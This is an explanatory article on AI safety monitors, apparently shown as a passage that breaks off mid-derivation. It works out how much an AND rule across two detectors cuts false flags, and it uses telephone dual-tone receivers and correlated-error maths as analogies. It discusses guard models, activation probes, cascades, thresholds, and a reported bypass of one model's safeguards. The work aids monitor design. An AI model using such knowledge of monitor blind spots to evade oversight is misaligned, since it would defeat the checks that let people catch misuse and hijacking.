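# How far requiring two detectors to agree cuts false flags in AI monitors

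## Detectors, false flags and the rule that two must agree

An AI monitor watches an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions and decides whether to flag them. Companies that offer large language models to the public run monitors to catch people asking for help with, say, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers are also building monitors for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as mail clients and payment services, in case an outsider takes control of one. All of these monitors miss some of what they should catch and flag some things that are harmless. One way to reduce these false flags is to use two detectors and act only when both fire on the same input. Telephone and radio engineers have used this rule for decades to avoid mistaking speech for signalling tones. Some AI monitors now combine classifiers in the same way. The benefit depends largely on whether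 the two classifiers make mistakes on the same inputs.

### Scores, thresholds and kinds of detector

A detector is anything that reads an input and either flags it or doesn't. Most detectors in AI monitors first compute a score, which rises as the input looks more suspicious, and flag the input when the score passes a fixed threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one, built at the AI company Anthropic. It reads a chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it, updates its score at every token (a word or a piece of one), and cuts the answer off once the score exceeds the threshold.

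Two kinds of detector are common. A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes how Meta made the first Llama Guard by further training Llama 2, its general-purpose model. Llama Guard was itself trained further to make a later pair of guard models, Aegis-Guard. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) also lists WildGuard and IBM's Granite Guardian. A probe is a much smaller, simple classifier that reads the monitored model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their probes at Google DeepMind cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

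Lowering a threshold makes a detector catch more harmful inputs and fire on more harmless ones. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tuned for caution refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. For a later version, which covered only chemical weapons, they searched for the combination of thresholds that caught the most attacks while staying under fixed limits on false flags. Refusals then rose by only 0.38 percentage points over a model with no classifiers. (They had also widened the training data on harmless topics, so the thresholds don't deserve all the credit.)

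Companies sometimes accept more false flags on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably benign so that fewer harmful ones get through. After Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

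### Why false flags swamp the real ones

In a hypothetical set of a million inputs, 100 are harmful, and a detector fires on 90 of those and on 1% of the rest.

| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All inputs | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

A false flag occurs when a detector fires on an input that lacks what it is meant to detect. The false-flag rate is the share of harmless inputs on which the detector fires, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. Recall is the share of inputs deserving a flag on which it fires, here 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 90 out of 10,089, or only 0.9%. Someone working through the flags would open about 111 false ones for every real one.

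By ordinary standards there is nothing wrong with this detector. The harmless inputs simply outnumber the harmful ones by 10,000 to 1, so a small share of them is still a crowd. Write π for the share of inputs that are harmful, R for recall and F for the false-flag rate. Then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply this formula to detectors they ran themselves to find what share of alerts would be right when attacks are rare. They also audited eleven published evaluations, where attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in test sets that included both classes. The detector in the table would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half attacks. The same detector's precision would be 89% if 8% of samples were harmful, the share that *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark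 for monitors, takes as realistic. It would fall to 65% at 2% harmful and to the table's 0.9% at 1 in 10,000.

The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested were weaker than this hypothetical one. One, a simple statistical model based on which tools an agent calls and how, scores a random attacked session above a random clean one 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions under attack, it would still raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of clean sessions that resemble attacks moved precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

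Axelsson (1999) made the same argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, about a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, some 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-flag rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Recall matters far less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the 1 in 100,000 rate only reduces the share of real alarms from two-thirds to 58%. Likewise, in the table above, perfect recall would raise precision from 0.9% to 1.0%, while dividing the false-flag rate by a hundred would raise it to 47%. Axelsson also expected a security officer who sees mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them and so miss the real intrusions.

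False flags in AI monitors also affect users. When a classifier fires on a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic reported at the model's launch in June 2026 that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and it had blocked almost all biology questions outright. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that two months later the company rewrote the rules behind the biology classifier, retrained it, and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, counting justified and unjustified fallbacks together. Improving one detector is therefore an alternative to consider before adding a second.

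A monitor's false-flag rate depends on the pool of harmless inputs used to measure it. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The same thresholds flag 2.0% to 3.6% of a similar pool from another collection. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms on agent sessions and got 18.7% to 20.0% on the test data. A change of language can raise the rate more. *Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that multilingual guard models wrongly flag 16% to 17% of Polish prompts.

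People also disagree about which inputs are harmless. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a notable portion of that guard model's apparent false flags to questionable labels, on prompts that arguably deserved the flag. The model's developers have an interest in this conclusion, but it's plausible. If an input is wrongly labelled harmless, two good detectors will both flag it, and their agreement will count as a shared mistake.

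### Both, either, or one after the other

Two detectors can disagree about the same input, so a monitor needs a rule for combining their results. Under the AND rule, the monitor fires only if both detectors fire, while under the OR rule it fires if either does. Doctors face the same choice when they combine diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the medical nicknames "believe the negative" for AND and "believe the positive" for OR.

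The OR rule suits a designer who fears misses. Sharma and colleagues used it with two classifiers, one reading the user's prompt and the other reading the model's answer, either of which can block the exchange. In a sample of attacks from their testing programme, about 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% once they added the prompt classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers. But the false flags from each detector add up. If two detectors each fire on 1% of harmless inputs, the OR rule fires on between 1% and 2% of them, depending on how far the two sets overlap.

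The AND rule flags an input only when both detectors flag it. Its false-flag rate is the joint false-flag rate, the share of harmless inputs that both detectors flag. This rate can't exceed the lower of the two individual rates. Adding a second detector under this rule can remove false flags but can't create them, though it can also remove true flags.

A cascade runs the detectors in sequence. One that is cheaper to run reads everything and passes whatever looks suspicious to a second, whose verdict decides. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a successor to the system of Sharma and colleagues, describe a cascade whose first stage is about a third of the size of its second and costs about a third as much to run. Because the first stage can only escalate, not refuse, they could set its threshold low, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the second stage.

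Running the second detector only on inputs that the first has flagged is the AND rule in another form, because the monitor still flags an input only when both detectors do. The second detector skips the inputs that the first did not flag, but its results on those could not have changed the outcome. Similarly, Böttcher and Felder (2025) note in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* that swapping the order of medical tests changes the expected cost of testing but not the value of the information. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on diagnosing tropical diseases, points out that HIV testing works in sequence too, with a highly sensitive test first and a highly specific one to confirm the positives. As Fanshawe and colleagues note, a case that the first test misses is lost however good the second test is.

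Developers build cascades largely to save computation, and a loose first stage limits how much a cascade reduces false flags. Suppose the first stage flags a tenth of harmless inputs. If the two stages' errors were independent, the first stage would remove nine-tenths of the second stage's false flags. But a harmless input that the second stage flags is probably more likely than others to be flagged by the first stage too, so the actual reduction is presumably smaller.

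Some cascades are not AND rules, because the first stage can raise a flag alone. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds. Below the lower one the monitor clears the input, between the two a language model decides, and above the upper one the probe flags the input by itself. In that top band, a mistake by the probe is enough for a false flag. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a similar medical rule, "believe the extreme", in which only patients with an indeterminate first result take the second test. The cascade in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also forwards the cases where the probe is most uncertain, so the probe alone decides the ones where it is confident. Two detectors have to agree if the first stage can never raise a flag alone and the second can only confirm or clear what the first forwards.

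### One in 100, twice

If each detector wrongly flags one harmless input in 100, the pair might wrongly flag only one in 10,000. On the million inputs above, that would reduce the false flags from 9,999 to about 100, alongside somewhat fewer than 90 real ones. A reviewer could read all of them in a day or two.

Multiplying the two rates is correct if the detectors are independent, meaning that on harmless inputs one detector's firing doesn't change the chance that the other fires. Böttcher and Felder assume the equivalent for medical tests because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers usually report each test's performance separately, but they acknowledge that real results may be correlated. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* makes the same assumption with the same caveat, and suggests that fever and loss of taste might come close to satisfying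 it in some viral infections.

The usual measure of how far two detectors depart from independence is their error correlation, φ, the correlation between their yes-or-no errors on the same inputs. It is 0 under independence. At the other extreme, φ = 1, both detectors fire on exactly the same harmless inputs, the pair errs once in 100 just as each detector did alone, and the second one has contributed nothing. Between those two cases lies a hundredfold difference in false flags. (A pair could in principle beat 1 in 10,000, if one detector tended to stay silent where the other erred.)

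Even if two detectors are independent, the calculated joint rate is only as reliable as the two individual rates behind it. If each detector flags 1% of one pool of harmless prompts and 2% to 3.6% of another, both would flag 1 in 10,000 prompts in the first pool and between 4 and 13 in 10,000 in the second. There are also obvious reasons to doubt that AI monitors are independent. Almost any detector is likely to flag a toxicology student's question about how ricin kills cells, and two detectors trained on the same examples are particularly likely to both flag it.

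## How a dual-tone receiver makes two decoders agree

Telephone engineers dealt with detectors that err on the same inputs long before anyone built an AI monitor. A telephone network sends some control signals as audible tones over the same wires that carry conversation. A receiver detects a tone with a tone decoder, a narrow filter followed by a threshold, which fires when there is enough energy at the tone's frequency. Speech has energy at most of the frequencies a telephone line carries, so a voice sometimes makes a decoder fire when nobody has sent a signal. Engineers call this talk-off. Weaver and Newell's *In-Band Single-Frequency Signaling* (1954) describes long-distance Bell lines on which a continuous tone meant that the line was idle, so speech that resembled the tone for long enough might cut off the speaker's call.

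### How easily speech imitates a single tone

The simplest ways to keep speech from setting off a receiver are to send a tone that voices seldom produce and to make the receiver wait longer before accepting it. Early standards for international calls did both. *Signalling in the International Manual Service* (1988), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets telephone standards, traces one of them to 1934. That standard used a 500 Hz tone interrupted 20 times a second. Later equipment for the same service had to wait at least 100 milliseconds (ms) before accepting a signal.

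Flowers and Weir (1949), in *The Influence of Signal Imitation on the Reception of Voice-Frequency Signals*, concluded that engineers could reduce talk-off as far as they liked if they accepted more complicated equipment and slower signalling. At the London trunk exchange they connected test equipment with more than 1,200 valves to nine working long-distance circuits. They then counted how many times an hour the callers' speech imitated a single tone, and for how long each time:

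| Tone | Any duration | Over 50 ms | Over 100 ms | Over 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 675 Hz | 1,094 | 302 | 75 | 8.4 |
| 1,175 Hz | 1,067 | 373 | 99 | 5.2 |
| 1,675 Hz | 866 | 118 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 2,175 Hz | 479 | 34 | 1.5 | 0 |

These counts were already reduced by a guard circuit, which keeps a decoder silent when there is too much energy at other frequencies. The equipment counted imitations less than a second apart as one, so the largest figures are too low. Requiring the tone to last 100 ms removes 93% of the false signals at 675 Hz. Also raising the tone to 2,175 Hz leaves only 1.5 an hour. Tests in London, Paris and Zurich also led the international standards committee to conclude that tones had to be at 2,000 Hz or higher to avoid unduly long signals, according to ITU's *General Recommendations on Telephone Switching and Signalling* (1989).

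Schenker (1960), in *Pushbutton Calling with a Two-Group Voice Frequency Code*, kept Bell's push-button dialling tones between about 700 and 1,700 Hz because ordinary telephone connections weaken and distort other frequencies. His receiver had only about 40 ms to recognise a signal because it had to keep up with the fastest dialling. In the London tests, speech imitated a 675 Hz or 1,175 Hz tone for longer than 50 ms more than 300 times an hour. Schenker considered a single tone too easy to imitate and used two at once. He saw no merit in a third if two were enough, since each extra tone takes a share of the limited signal power and may add to the cost of the telephone.

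### Two decoders and an AND gate

Several other systems send tones in pairs. Long-distance exchanges used pairs chosen from six frequencies to pass telephone numbers to each other. Ground stations use SELCAL to call a particular aircraft by radio, and Motorola's Quik Call I format calls a particular two-way radio. Each system's receiver has a decoder for each tone and connects the decoders' outputs to an AND gate, a circuit that applies the AND rule. Protection from speech wasn't always the reason for using pairs, as Schenker notes that the designers of the long-distance system did not set out to minimise talk-off.

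The patent *Multifrequency signal receiver* (1964) shows the logic for push-button dialling gate by gate. Each of the eight tones, four low and four high, has its own decoder. The four low decoders feed one OR gate, the four high decoders feed another, and the two OR gates feed an AND gate, whose output is on only while at least one low tone and at least one high tone are present together. A timing circuit then checks that the overlap lasts about 30 ms. If it does, the receiver puts out the digit for about 50 ms. During that time it blocks the other six decoders so that speech following the digit can't add a third tone. It won't start another digit until the first signal has ended.

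The OR gates make speech more likely to cause a false detection than one fixed pair of decoders would, because the receiver accepts any of 16 tone combinations.

### Schenker's receiver, step by step

Each button in Schenker's design sends one tone from a low group (697, 770, 852 and 941 Hz) and one from a high group (1,094, 1,209, 1,336 and 1,477 Hz). The international standard later replaced 1,094 Hz with 1,633 Hz and kept the other seven frequencies. Pressing a button also disables the telephone's microphone, so the caller's voice can't interfere with the digit being sent. The voice can interfere between digits, when the microphone is live and the receiver is waiting for the next digit.

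The receiver sends the incoming sound down two paths. Each path starts with a band-elimination filter, which weakens one range of frequencies and lets everything else through. One filter weakens the high group and the other weakens the low group, so a genuine signal leaves one dominant tone in each path. Schenker rejected filters that pass only the wanted group because they would also remove most of the rest of the speech, which the next stage needs.

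That stage is a limiter, an amplifier with so much gain that its output flips between two fixed levels whenever the input crosses zero. Loud and quiet inputs therefore come out at the same size. When the input is a mixture, the strongest component determines most of the crossings and dominates the output. A tone thus gets the limiter's full output when it enters alone, and less when it enters with other sounds of similar strength.

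Each limiter feeds four tuned circuits, one for each tone in the group. A decoder fires only if its tone's output power is within about 2.5 decibels (dB) of the most the limiter can deliver, or at least 56% of what it would be if the tone were alone. An unwanted component as strong as the tone reduces the tone's power by 3 dB, or half, so the decoder does not fire.

The last test checks for agreement by requiring one tone from each group to be present at the same time, without a break, for about 40 ms. Speech changes quickly, so a longer requirement would reject more of it but would also miss digits from people who press the buttons fast.

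Schenker also made use of an imperfection in the filters, which weaken the unwanted group by only about 17 dB. The two tones of a genuine signal reach the receiver within 5 dB of each other, so in each path the unwanted tone ends up at least 12 dB below the wanted one and has hardly any effect. But if a voice produces a strong component at 770 Hz and another at 1,336 Hz that is 17 dB weaker, the two are equally strong after filtering in the high path, and the high decoder does not respond. The receiver thus checks that the two tones have similar strengths without an extra circuit.

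### A vowel can set off both

The two decoders' errors on speech aren't independent. In a vowel, the vocal cords simultaneously produce a fundamental frequency and a long series of harmonics at whole-number multiples of it, and the mouth and throat strengthen some of them. A vowel with a strong harmonic at a low-group frequency is therefore more likely than a random moment of conversation to have another at a high-group frequency. Pauses also add to the correlation, since silence triggers neither decoder. If someone cut a conversation into short slices and scored each decoder on each slice, their error correlation φ would almost certainly be positive.

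Consonants spread their energy over many frequencies at similar strengths, so no single tone can dominate a limiter, and Schenker considered them harmless. A whistle is close to a pure tone and should set off at most one decoder. But a loud whistle overloaded the carbon microphones of the time, which added harmonics that could supply the second tone.

In the early 1960s Bell Labs collected pieces of speech that had registered as digits. According to *Spectral Characteristics of Digit-Stimulating Speech Sounds* (1963), such sounds should in theory have two sharply dominant peaks in the spectrum and a strongly repeating waveform for some minimum time. A sustained vowel fits that description if two of its harmonics are much stronger than the rest. The sounds were so rare and brief that the researchers needed special procedures to collect and analyse them.

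### Frequencies that harmonics tend to miss

Because harmonics come at whole-number multiples of a fundamental, any two of them are in a ratio such as 2:3 or 4:7. Schenker counted about 65 combinations of harmonics, from voices with a fundamental of 100 Hz or higher, that would put one component in the lower part of the signalling band and one in the upper part. He chose tones whose pairs would avoid as many of these as possible. Within each group, each tone is 21/19 times the one below it, and the gap between the groups is one and a half such steps. None of the 16 pairs has a ratio close to 1:2, 2:3, 3:4, 3:5, 4:5 or 5:6. Avoiding these ratios also avoids higher harmonics with the same ratios, such as the sixth and ninth, which are in the ratio 2:3.

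The digit 5 on a modern keypad is a pair of tones at 770 and 1,336 Hz. Each decoder has to accept frequencies within 2% of its tone, because neither the telephone nor the receiver is perfectly accurate. The low decoder accepts 755 to 785 Hz and the high one 1,309 to 1,363 Hz. A vowel could have a harmonic at exactly 770 Hz.

- If a higher harmonic is in the ratio 3:2 to it, that harmonic is at 1,155 Hz, which falls in the gap between the decoders for 1,094 and 1,209 Hz.
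- If the ratio is 5:3, the higher harmonic is at 1,283 Hz, in the gap between the decoders for 1,209 and 1,336 Hz.

The second of these narrowly misses the high decoder's range. At 785.4 Hz, the top of the low decoder's range, the harmonic in the ratio 5:3 is at 1,309.0 Hz, and the high decoder's range begins at 1,309.3 Hz.

Receivers at the far end of certain long-distance circuits had to accept another 10 Hz on either side of each range, because those circuits shifted every frequency slightly. A vowel with a fundamental of 263 Hz has its third harmonic at 789 Hz and its fifth at 1,315 Hz, and these more tolerant receivers would accept both. Schenker points out that larger ranges make talk-off from vowels more likely.

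Even the strict version accepts some more complicated ratios. A voice at 191 Hz, an ordinary pitch for a woman, has its fourth harmonic at 764 Hz and its seventh at 1,337 Hz. A man's voice at 110 Hz has its seventh harmonic at 770 Hz and its twelfth at 1,320 Hz. Both voices trigger both decoders. Schenker acknowledged that 18 of his 65 combinations remained, and no set of frequencies could plausibly avoid them all while leaving the decoders wide enough to accept real signals.

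### Guard action

Schenker relied on the rest of the vowel to deal with the remaining combinations. The man's voice at 110 Hz has nine harmonics between 700 and 1,700 Hz, and only two of them match the digit 5. The other seven and the harmonics outside that range also enter the limiters, except for any that the filters weaken. If a matching harmonic isn't much stronger than everything else in its path, its share of the output drops by more than 2.5 dB and its decoder stays silent. Engineers call this guard action, because energy at the wrong frequencies counts as evidence against a signal even when the right frequencies are present.

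Guard action and the choice of frequencies each handle cases the other may miss. When two harmonics are in a simple ratio such as 2:3, the fundamental can be high, so the harmonics lie far apart and there may be few others around to trigger the guard. The chosen frequencies avoid those ratios. When the ratio is complicated, the fundamental has to be low, so there are many other harmonics. Schenker thought these would probably be strong enough together to keep the decoders silent.

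This works because the two decoders' shared mistakes have a known cause that leaves traces a genuine signal lacks. A vowel that produces two harmonics always produces others too. An engineer who knew that the decoders tended to err together, but not why, would have had no reason to use the rest of the spectrum.

A designer can strengthen the guard by boosting the frequencies outside the signalling range before the filters. But this also amplifies line noise, and with too much boost the noise would block real digits. Flowers and Weir described the setting of their guard circuit as a compromise for a similar reason, since speech arriving with a genuine signal can stop the receiver from responding to the signal.

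A later patent, *Dual tone detector operable in the presence of speech or background noise* (1995), adds a second layer of agreement by feeding the same input to two complete tone detectors, one built with bandpass filters and the other with band-reject filters. The bandpass detector is prone to false tones, as Schenker's reasoning would predict, because its filters discard energy that could have shown the sound was a voice. The device reports a tone when both detectors fire. If only the bandpass detector fires, the device mutes the voice input and reports a tone only if both then fire. Muting presumably helps because speech is the most likely reason for the band-reject detector to have missed a real tone. It also removes any speech that made the bandpass detector fire by mistake.

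### One tone after the other

In some radio paging systems, such as Motorola's Quik Call II, a pager responds only if it receives one tone and then a second, each within set times. A single vowel can't trigger the pager, however many harmonics it has, because they all arrive together. A false page requires two separate chance matches in the right order.

The two errors may still be related, since the same person is probably still talking at about the same pitch when the second tone is due. But the main reason a dual-tone receiver's two decoders err together, the harmonics of one sound, no longer applies. Timing also helps on its own. In the London counts above, lengthening the required tone from 50 to 200 ms reduced talk-off at 675 Hz by a factor of 36 with only one decoder.

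Sending two tones in turn takes longer than sending them together. The delay is acceptable for a pager, but the telephone exchanges whose requirements ITU lists have to accept digits arriving as little as 93 to 125 ms apart. That leaves little time for two successive tones, each long enough to stand out from speech. Where more time is available, designers can combine the two methods, as in SELCAL and Quik Call I, which send one pair of tones and then another. A remote-control code of several push-button digits works in a similar way, because speech would have to imitate every digit in the right order.

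### How often speech still gets through

Bell first tried push-button dialling with some 400 customers, and Schenker reported that they liked it. After larger field trials, Battista, Morrison and Nash (1963) concluded from the results, in *Signaling system and receiver for Touch-Tone calling*, that the system would work satisfactorily over all types of standard customer line. This conclusion covers the system as a whole and doesn't separate talk-off from the other ways a digit can go wrong.

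The limits that telephone companies set for their receivers are more specific. ITU lists several:

| Telephone company or administration | False digits allowed | Per 100 hours of speech |
|---|---|---|
| NTT (Japan) | 6 in 46 hours | 13 |
| Australia | 5 in 50 hours | 10 |
| Denmark | 46 in 100 hours | 46 |
| AT&T, digits 0 to 9 only | 1 in 3,000 calls | |
| AT&T, all 16 signals | 1 in 1,500 calls | |

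These figures are requirements, not measurements, and they assume slightly different speech volumes, so they don't show that Australian receivers were better than Danish ones. AT&T's figures do illustrate the effect of the OR gates. They permit twice as many false digits when a receiver recognises 16 signals instead of 10, because speech can then match more tone pairs.

Testing a receiver against such limits takes a lot of speech. Flowers and Weir knew from earlier work that most talk-off comes from a very small proportion of speakers and depends on how they speak, so a few volunteers reading a script could easily produce none. Engineers therefore use standard recordings. *VoIP Voice and Fax Signal Processing*, a handbook on internet telephony, describes test tapes from Telcordia and Mitel, which come with a benchmark for the number of false digits. It also warns that connecting a tape player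 to a telephone line can change the volume, which makes the count less reliable.

ETSI's *Access and Terminals (AT); Specification of Dual-Tone Multi-Frequency (DTMF) Transmitters and Receivers* (2006), a European standard, allows 46 false digits in 100 hours of speech, the same limit as Denmark's, and describes a way to shorten the test. Testers start with about 10 hours of speech from men and women in at least four languages. They play it to a simple reference receiver, which has filters for the two groups, eight tone decoders and logic that looks for a valid pair, but no other protection. Each time this receiver mistakes speech for a digit, they cut out the surrounding 100 to 200 ms. They join these clips with short pauses to make a recording of about 20 minutes. A receiver passes if it registers no more than five false digits when the recording is played to it.

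The procedure also shows how well a bare AND gate, which only requires the two decoders to agree, would perform. Each cutting and its pause take 250 to 500 ms, so 20 minutes holds roughly 2,400 to 4,800 cuttings. A bare AND gate would therefore produce four to eight false digits per minute of speech. To pass, a real receiver has to reject all but about one in 500 to 1,000 of these, using guard action, timing and any other checks its designer adds.

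It is harder to establish how many false signals the AND gate itself had already removed. ETSI doesn't record how often each of the reference receiver's decoders fires on its own, and neither Schenker nor the ITU standards compare one tone with two. Flowers and Weir did compare them, by also counting the moments when speech imitated two neighbouring test frequencies at once. Single tones were most vulnerable at around 1,100 Hz. Pairs had no such peak but otherwise followed the same pattern, with far less talk-off above 2,000 Hz. Flowers and Weir saw no evidence that moving the two frequencies further apart would help, though they didn't test it. Distance may well make little difference, because a vowel's harmonics extend across the whole band.

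ETSI's starting figure already includes the benefit of Schenker's frequencies, because the reference receiver uses seven of his eight tones. He avoided 47 of the 65 troublesome combinations, which would reduce talk-off from harmonics by a factor of 3.6 if all 65 were equally common in speech. The true benefit was probably larger, because the combinations he avoided include the simple ratios, which guard action is least able to catch.

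## How much agreement can cut false flags

To calculate how much an AND rule reduces false flags, we need to know how often each detector flags harmless inputs and how often both flag the same one. The telephone standards give only the rate for both together. With two classifiers, all three rates are easy to count, and a short formula connects them.

### The joint false-flag rate

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two detectors' false-flag rates, and let p₁₂ be the rate at which both flag the same harmless input. For each harmless input, a detector scores 1 if it flags the input and 0 if it doesn't. The first detector's scores average p₁ and the second's average p₂. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both detectors flag the input, so the products average p₁₂.

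The covariance of two variables is the average of their products minus the product of their averages, which here is p₁₂ − p₁p₂. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

and, solving for the joint rate,

p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

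If the two detectors err independently, φ is 0 and only p₁p₂ remains. The second term is the increase in joint false flags when the detectors tend to err on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use the same formula for attacks that get past two safeguards at once. They point out that it assumes both safeguards read the same input. The formula no longer applies if the first safeguard rewrites the prompt before the second receives it.

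Whatever φ is, the joint rate can't exceed the smaller of the two rates, and it can't fall below zero or below p₁ + p₂ − 1 (Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth, 2024, *Measuring Dependence between Events*). For detectors that rarely fire, the lower limit is zero, so two such detectors could in principle never err on the same input. The AND rule would then remove every false flag.

It is often easier to write the joint rate using c, the chance that the second detector fires on a harmless input that the first has already flagged. Then p₁₂ = p₁c, so the AND rule multiplies the first detector's false flags by c.

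### Two detectors at 1% each

With p₁ = p₂ = 1%, the formula becomes p₁₂ = 0.01% + φ × 0.99%. The table applies it to the million inputs from the first section, of which 999,900 are harmless. The last column assumes, in the pair's favor, that it keeps all 90 true flags that one detector raised.

| φ | Joint false-flag rate | Cut in false flags | False flags | Precision at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
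| 0 | 0.01% | 100-fold | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.020% | 50-fold | 199 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.109% | 9-fold | 1,090 | 7.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.307% | 3-fold | 3,070 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.505% | 2-fold | 5,050 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1% | none | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Most of the benefit is lost in the top rows of the table, where the correlation is still small. A correlation of 0.01, which would count as negligible in most fields, already halves the benefit, because the rate of joint false flags from independent errors is so low (0.01%) that almost any shared error outweighs it. By φ = 0.1, the pair has lost more than nine-tenths of the cut expected if their errors were independent.

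A second detector can still be worth having at that point. Alotaibi and Ahmed argue this for attacks, where a second safeguard helps if it blocks some that the first lets through. Similarly, cutting false flags from 9,999 to 3,070 gives a reviewer less to read, but a reviewer who planned for 100 will still need about thirty times as many hours.

### The ceiling on the cut

It is tempting to think that better detectors would fix this. When both detectors have the same rate p, the cut is p divided by the joint rate, or

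cut = 1 / (φ + p(1 − φ))

For any φ above zero, the denominator of that fraction is never smaller than φ, so the cut can't exceed 1/φ. With φ at 0.1, the limit is tenfold. Two detectors with false-flag rates of 1% give a cut of 9.2, two at 0.1% give 9.9, and two at 0.01% give 9.99. If the detectors were independent, the cuts would be 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Improving the detectors lowers the joint rate roughly in proportion to p, but barely increases the cut from requiring them to agree.

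But the ceiling holds only for a given φ, and φ usually changes with the thresholds. The direction of the change depends on where the shared errors come from. If two detectors' scores on harmless inputs follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, setting both thresholds for 1% false flags gives a φ of about 0.12, and requiring agreement cuts false flags about 8-fold. Tightening both thresholds to 0.1% lowers φ to about 0.05 and raises the reduction to about 18-fold, because extreme scores coincide less often than moderately high ones.

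Suppose instead that 0.05% of harmless inputs look so much like harmful ones that every detector flags them, and that the detectors are independent on everything else. If each detector has a 1% false-flag rate, φ is about 0.05 and requiring two to agree cuts false flags 17-fold. At 0.1% each, φ is 0.5 and the cut is only 2-fold, because half of each detector's false flags now come from those few inputs. Raising the thresholds has already removed errors that agreement would have removed. AI monitors probably face a mix of both cases, and only measurement at the thresholds in use can show the proportions.

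### When the two rates differ

Two detectors can't fire on exactly the same harmless inputs, as a φ of 1 requires, if one of them fires more often than the other. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the most overlap they can have is for every false flag of the first to be a false flag of the second as well. Putting p₁₂ = p₁ into the formula gives the highest possible correlation:

φ max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

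For rates of 1% and 10%, the largest possible φ is 0.30. With two equal rates of 1%, the AND rule removed two-thirds of the false flags at nearly the same φ. With the unequal rates, adding the looser detector to the stricter one removes none. A cascade whose first stage passes on a tenth of its traffic is in roughly this position, so a modest φ between its stages is not evidence that they err on different inputs.

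Pohle and colleagues illustrate the problem with a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. Two of 199 vaccinated patients died, against 19 of 158 unvaccinated ones. That looks like a strong association, but φ is only 0.23, because far more people recovered than had been vaccinated. They recommend other measures, including Cole's coefficient, which is 0.83 for the same data. For positively related events it equals Loevinger's H, which Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, shows to be what φ and several similar measures turn into once they are rescaled to have a maximum of 1. In the notation used here, with p₁ again the smaller rate,

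H = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / (p₁ − p₁p₂)

Whatever the detectors' false-flag rates, H is 0 when their false flags are independent and 1 when the looser detector also raises every false flag the stricter one raises. When the rates are equal, H equals φ. A published φ between detectors with unequal rates is hard to interpret without those rates, and the chance c is usually more informative than either coefficient.

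### Why separately built detectors err together

Software engineers studied shared errors in the 1970s and 1980s through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a railway system in Gothenburg that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A green light therefore required both programs to agree, which is an AND rule. Below, a program that fails on an input corresponds to a detector that flags a harmless input.

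Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently, despite the hope that they would. Applied to detectors, their model covers all the detectors that competent teams might build for a given job. Each harmless input x has a difficulty θ(x), the share of those detectors that would fire on it. A question about the weather might have a difficulty near zero, while a toxicology student's question about ricin might have a difficulty of 0.5.

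Pick one detector at random and its expected false-flag rate is the average difficulty, p. Then pick a second, with no connection to the first. On any particular input, the chance that both fire is θ(x) × θ(x), so for that input the two really are independent. The joint rate over all inputs is the average of θ², and by the definition of variance

average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

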